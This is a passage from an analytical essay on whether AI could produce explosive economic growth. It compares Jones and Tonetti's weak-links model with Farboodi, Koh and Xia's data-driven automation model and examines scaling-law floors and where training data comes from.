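The estimates also depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true rate of automation were half what ChatGPT reported, the estimated minimum advantage of machines over people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge this and label the March draft preliminary.

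### Does AI break the historical pattern?

Critics' more basic objection is that past automation may be a bad guide to AI. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) points out that the data end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have had much effect on them. Earlier machines each did a few tasks, so automating the next task usually meant inventing another machine. A robot that could learn most jobs would remove many weak links at once. The blogger expects such robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30% by 2040.

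Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, finds a related gap in the model. Jones and Tonetti assume that a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task, but companies can aim their research at the tasks that hold them back, and automating a task becomes more profitable as the task becomes scarcer.

This is a serious objection, but the incentive to automate expensive work isn't new. Childcare and construction have long been expensive, and machines still do little of the work. Jones also gives the example of self-driving cars, which have taken more than 20 years to develop since a 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles. A good test would be whether robots that master one physical job can do many others without years of extra engineering. If they can, the historical rate of automation is the wrong number to put into the model. The model itself might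 still be useful, since Bayesian Investor expects it to produce fast growth once it includes faster automation.

### How AI could change research

The feedback should appear first in research, where AI already does some of the work. Jones and Tonetti mention AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts how proteins fold. ChatGPT's proof of the explosion condition is a small example from economics.

In the model, such work raises β. But in an essay with the same title as his slides, Jones observes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He expects growth to accelerate only once machines take over the vast majority of these weak links.

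AI might also raise φ. Coey suggests that AI makes earlier work easier for scientists to find and combine. Aghion and colleagues argue that people have to learn more and more before they can add anything new, and that an AI might absorb far more existing knowledge than a person can. Neither advantage would help much if research is getting harder because the best ideas have already been found.

The change would have to be large. If α is one third and machines do all the research, growth explodes only if φ rises from −2 to above −0.5. After the stock of ideas doubles, keeping it growing at the same rate would take 2.8 times as much research if φ is −0.5, compared with eight times if φ is −2. Coey's evidence that AI is changing research in this way is still anecdotal.

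## Farboodi, Koh and Xia: how data and capital together can produce explosive growth

Explosive growth can occur without automated research. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi and colleagues leave research out and study what happens when ordinary work produces the data machines need to take it over.

### How doing a task helps to automate it

In their model, the economy's output depends on many tasks, and either people or machines can do each one. Doing one unit of a task adds one unit of data on that task, as each mile does for Jones and Tonetti's self-driving cars. If D is the stock of data on a task, the amount of it that one machine can do is proportional to

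D^η

where the data exponent η is between zero and one. People's productivity stays fixed, and firms use machines for a task whenever they are cheaper.

Suppose a person costs $30 an hour and completes one unit of a task per hour, while a machine rents for $60 an hour and completes D^η units per hour, where D is the amount of data. The machine is cheaper once it completes more than two units an hour. If η is 0.2, the value in most of the paper's simulations, this takes more than 32 units of data. Completing four units an hour would take 1,024. If the machine rented for $40 an hour instead, it could take over sooner, with about 4 units of data.

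The model differs from Farboodi and Veldkamp's in three ways:

- Data has no ceiling, as in Jones and Tonetti's formula.
- Data doesn't age. Farboodi and Veldkamp's firms forecast a moving target, whereas a task here stays the same, so a machine that has learned it can always do it.
- Machines replace people. In the earlier model data made products better, but capital kept its diminishing returns.

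### With a fixed number of machines, growth still fades

Farboodi and colleagues begin with an economy that can't build more machines. Machines still take over nearly all tasks in the end, as long as tasks are not too easy to substitute for one another, but this takes a very long time. By Proposition 4, the share of tasks that people do eventually shrinks in proportion to

t^(−η/(1−η))

where t is elapsed time. With η at 0.2 the exponent is −0.25, so the share halves only when elapsed time grows 16-fold. If people still did 10% of tasks after 20 years, they would do 5% after 320 years and 2.5% after 5,120.

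Automation is slow because machines are scarce. As data makes machines more productive, firms compete for the fixed supply and push up the cost of renting them relative to wages. People keep doing many tasks that machines could do because the machines are worth more in other tasks.

With data alone, output growth fades too, even without a ceiling or aging. Once machines do almost everything, output is close to D^η times a fixed number of machines, and data grows by the amount of output. With η at 0.2, output growth approaches 0.25/t, which is 0.5% a year after 50 years and 0.25% after 100. This is Solow's equation with data in place of capital. The feedback exponent ω is 1 − 1/η, or −4, compared with −2 for capital at its usual exponent of one third.

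Wages rise at first but stagnate in the long run, because workers crowd into a shrinking set of tasks, which cancels the benefit of better machines (Proposition 3).

### What changes when capital grows

The result reverses if people can invest part of output in more machines. Output then becomes infinite at a finite date (Proposition 7).

In an economy with little data, people can still produce something, so data keeps accumulating even if machines wear out faster than people replace them. Eventually the data makes each machine productive enough that savings more than replace the capital that wears out. If people save 20% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, this happens when a unit of capital yields more than 0.25 units of output a year.

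From then on capital grows as well. Data grows by the whole of output each year and capital by a share of it, so the two rise roughly together. If capital is always at least some fraction c of data, then

dD/dt ≥ c · D^(1+η)

Because the exponent is above one, data and output both become infinite at a finite date. Diminishing returns to data don't prevent this, because data and capital have increasing returns together, although neither does alone. With η at 0.2, doubling the data alone raises output by only 15%, but doubling both data and machines multiplies it by 2.3.

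The economist William Nordhaus described a similar singularity in 2021, but he assumed that machines' productivity grows at a steady rate by itself and that capital can easily substitute for labor. Farboodi, Koh and Xia need neither assumption. In their model, if output depends on a task that people still do, people keep doing it and producing data on it until machines can take it over. This removes the weak links that hold back growth in Jones and Tonetti's calibration, but only if machines can learn every essential task from data.

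### Identical tasks and no shared learning

The proof of Proposition 7 assumes that all tasks are identical and that data on one task doesn't help with any other. Farboodi and colleagues say this is in some sense the most pessimistic case, and they expect growth to be at least as fast in a more realistic economy.

Proposition 5 shows that under shared learning, where data on each task helps with every other task, directly or through a chain of intermediate tasks, the share of tasks left to people approaches zero. This holds however easily tasks substitute for one another, and even if the number of machines is fixed.

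If tasks aren't identical, the economy may never become fully automated. Suppose that tasks differ enough in how well machines learn from data, that they don't share data, and that the elasticity of substitution ε is above 1/η, which is 5 when η is 0.2. With a fixed number of machines, production then concentrates on tasks that already have plenty of data, and people keep doing some of the others forever (Proposition 2). Output may grow without those tasks, because other tasks can replace them.

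Differences between tasks can also cause delays. In one example, a core of data-rich tasks, such as coding, shares little data with the rest of the economy. Better learning within the core can then postpone automation elsewhere, because machines are used in the core instead. Proposition 7 does not cover how long such delays might last.

### How soon would growth explode?

The proposition doesn't give a date, but a simpler calculation, which isn't in the paper, gives a rough idea. Suppose that machines already do everything and never wear out, that people save a constant share of output, and that capital is proportional to data. Output is then proportional to D^(1+η), and the feedback exponent is

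ω = η/(1+η)

With η at 0.2, ω is one sixth. If growth starts at 3% a year, it takes 100 years to reach 6% and 180 to reach 30%, and the explosion comes after 200. Steeper diminishing returns delay the explosion but can't prevent it. With η at 0.5, it comes after 100 years, and with η at 0.06, the value Jones and Tonetti used for data, it takes almost 600.

These dates depend on the starting growth rate, and an economy that is not yet fully automated would follow a different path. Assuming a constant saving rate is less of a problem, because in the full model, where people choose how much to save, the rate becomes nearly constant as the explosion approaches. With η at 0.2 and a common assumption about how much people dislike uneven consumption, it settles at about 42% of output. This is high, but people would be earning extraordinary returns.

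### Which assumptions matter

We can compare the two papers with one production function,

Y = f(D) · K^α

where f(D) is the effect of data on productivity and α is the capital exponent. Suppose again that data grows with output, people save a constant share, and capital doesn't wear out.

| Effect of data | Exponents | What happens to output |
|---|---|---|
| Has a ceiling | α below 1 | Levels off once capital wears out; otherwise growth fades |
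| Has a ceiling | α = 1 | Grows at a steady rate in the long run, because of capital |
| No ceiling, f(D) = D^η | η + α below 1 | Rises without limit, but growth fades |
| No ceiling, f(D) = D^η | η + α above 1 | Explodes |

The two results are consistent because Farboodi and Veldkamp's main model belongs in the top row and *Data-Driven Automation* belongs in the bottom one. Without a ceiling, the feedback exponent is 1 − 1/(η+α). If α stays at one third, growth explodes only if η is above two thirds. If η is 0.2, α has to exceed 0.8. Under full automation α is one, so any positive η is enough.

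The aging of data matters much less. Even if data became worthless after a year, the usable stock would rise with output, and growth could still explode in an economy that started with enough capital.

A ceiling on how much data can raise productivity would rule out explosive growth, but growth could still be fast if the ceiling were high. Suppose machines do all the work, people save 20% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year, and a unit of capital yields 0.4 units of output. Growth is then 3%. If data could at most double machines' productivity, growth would rise to 11% and stay there.

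### Is there really no ceiling?

The formula D^η comes from scaling laws, which describe how an AI model's errors shrink as developers use more data and larger models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted one of the best known:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the number of tokens in its training data, and the other letters are constants. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large N and D become. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that it "should correspond to the entropy of natural text", the part no one could predict.

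To get from this law to D^η, Farboodi and colleagues assume that models are so large that A/N^a is negligible, drop E, and assume that productivity is one divided by the loss, perhaps raised to some power. They call the link between loss and productivity a substantial assumption. Dropping E is at least as important because, as Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* points out, keeping it would limit how much data can raise productivity.

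Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed most of the original data from a published chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. They estimated E at 1.82 and b at 0.37, compared with 1.69 and 0.28 in the original. By their fit, a very large model trained on 100 billion tokens has a loss of 2.01, of which 1.82 is irreducible. If productivity is one divided by the total loss, unlimited data would raise it by only 11%. In the example above, that would increase growth from 3% to 3.9%. If E were zero, each tenfold increase in data would multiply productivity by 2.3, without limit.

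Under the original fit, the remaining gain is 18% instead of 11%, even though the two fits use mostly the same data. Estimates of the floor generally vary this much, but there are good reasons to include one. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports fits to six language models with and without a floor. Leaving it out made the average squared error almost ten times larger and cut the estimated exponent nearly in half.

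A better fit still doesn't prove that the floor is real. Ignatov (2026), in *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection*, simulated error curves whose true floor was zero and fitted the standard formula to them. The fitted floor made up from 1% to 98% of the error, depending on the shape of the curve.

Fits that match the data almost equally well can also give different predictions for larger models. In a synthetic example in Mlodozeniec and Frei's *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), two nearly optimal fits, extrapolated to 300 times the scale of the data, differed 75-fold in their estimates of the computing power needed to reach the same loss. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), estimates of irreducible error are unreliable until the curve starts to flatten.

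More recent measurements also leave a wide range. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) uses a floor of 0.26 to 0.33 per byte for new web text. A fairly small model, with 9.7 billion parameters, had a loss of 0.45. If productivity were one divided by loss, removing all the avoidable loss would raise it by 34% with the higher floor and 72% with the lower one.

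For text, the best reason to believe in a floor is probably that people can finish the same sentence in many ways, and no amount of data is enough to know which one they will choose.

### Does the loss on text measure useful work?

The floor for text may be irrelevant to productivity. A model that drafts a business letter doesn't need to predict the exact words a particular person would have used, since many other letters would do just as well. A model could therefore do its work perfectly despite irreducible loss on text.

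*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) treats the floor as a property of the task that larger models and more data can't lower. A firm can still move the floor by redefining the task, for example by no longer having the machine do the subjective part. In the theory behind *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), the floor can also depend on which tasks a model's architecture can express. A better architecture might therefore lower it, though that gain would come from improved technology rather than more data.

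These replies weaken the case for a ceiling based on text, but they don't show that productivity can rise forever. A medical AI that made every diagnosis correctly would be enormously valuable, but its value would be finite, for the same reason that Farboodi and Veldkamp think a perfect forecast has finite value. For productivity to keep rising, each machine would have to do ever more work per hour as well as make fewer mistakes. Data might also help machines work faster by revealing better methods, but even a bricklaying robot with perfect technique needs time to move each brick.

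Farboodi and colleagues defend unlimited productivity on different grounds. They argue that automation depends on what it costs a machine to do a task, and that this cost would fall toward zero anyway as capital accumulates. This is a good argument for full automation but not for explosive growth, because if productivity has a ceiling, growth settles at a steady rate even with full automation.

### Where the data would come from

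Explosive growth also requires a growing supply of useful data. Farboodi and colleagues note that the computing power used to train leading AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year, much faster than the supply of training data. Developers have already used most of the text that people have written. To train models for specific jobs, they increasingly want records of how people do the work. Meta, for example, has moved to capture its employees' mouse movements and keystrokes.

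Companies also pay lawyers, doctors and bankers to produce training data. Windfall Trust observes that this supports the model by confirming that data on specific tasks is valuable, but also counts against it by suggesting that ordinary work doesn't produce enough of the right kind. If developers have to buy data from experts, its supply depends on how many experts they can hire, instead of rising automatically with output.

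Farboodi and colleagues expect this problem to be temporary, ending once machines can do a task at all. They sketch a version of the model in which a machine is useless until it has enough data to pass a threshold. The wait could be long, because with η at 0.2, doubling the threshold requires 32 times as much data.

Once machines do nearly all the work, they also produce nearly all the data. In the model, a unit of this data is worth as much as a unit from a person, and data from the thousandth repetition of a task is worth as much as data from the first. This is plausible for a driverless car that keeps meeting new situations, but less so for a system that drafts contracts, which may learn little from its own drafts unless someone checks them. If machines learned nothing from their own work, the loop would break even if productivity had no upper limit.

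The paper doesn't estimate η from data on real tasks. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* puts the data exponent for text at roughly 0.3 to 0.6, depending on model size, but that exponent is for the avoidable part of the loss, not for economic output. A more direct test would follow machines at a task they already do, such as driving taxis. If η is 0.2, output per machine should rise by about 15% each time the data doubles, after accounting for better hardware and software. An explosion would require such gains to continue long after the machines had become better than people.
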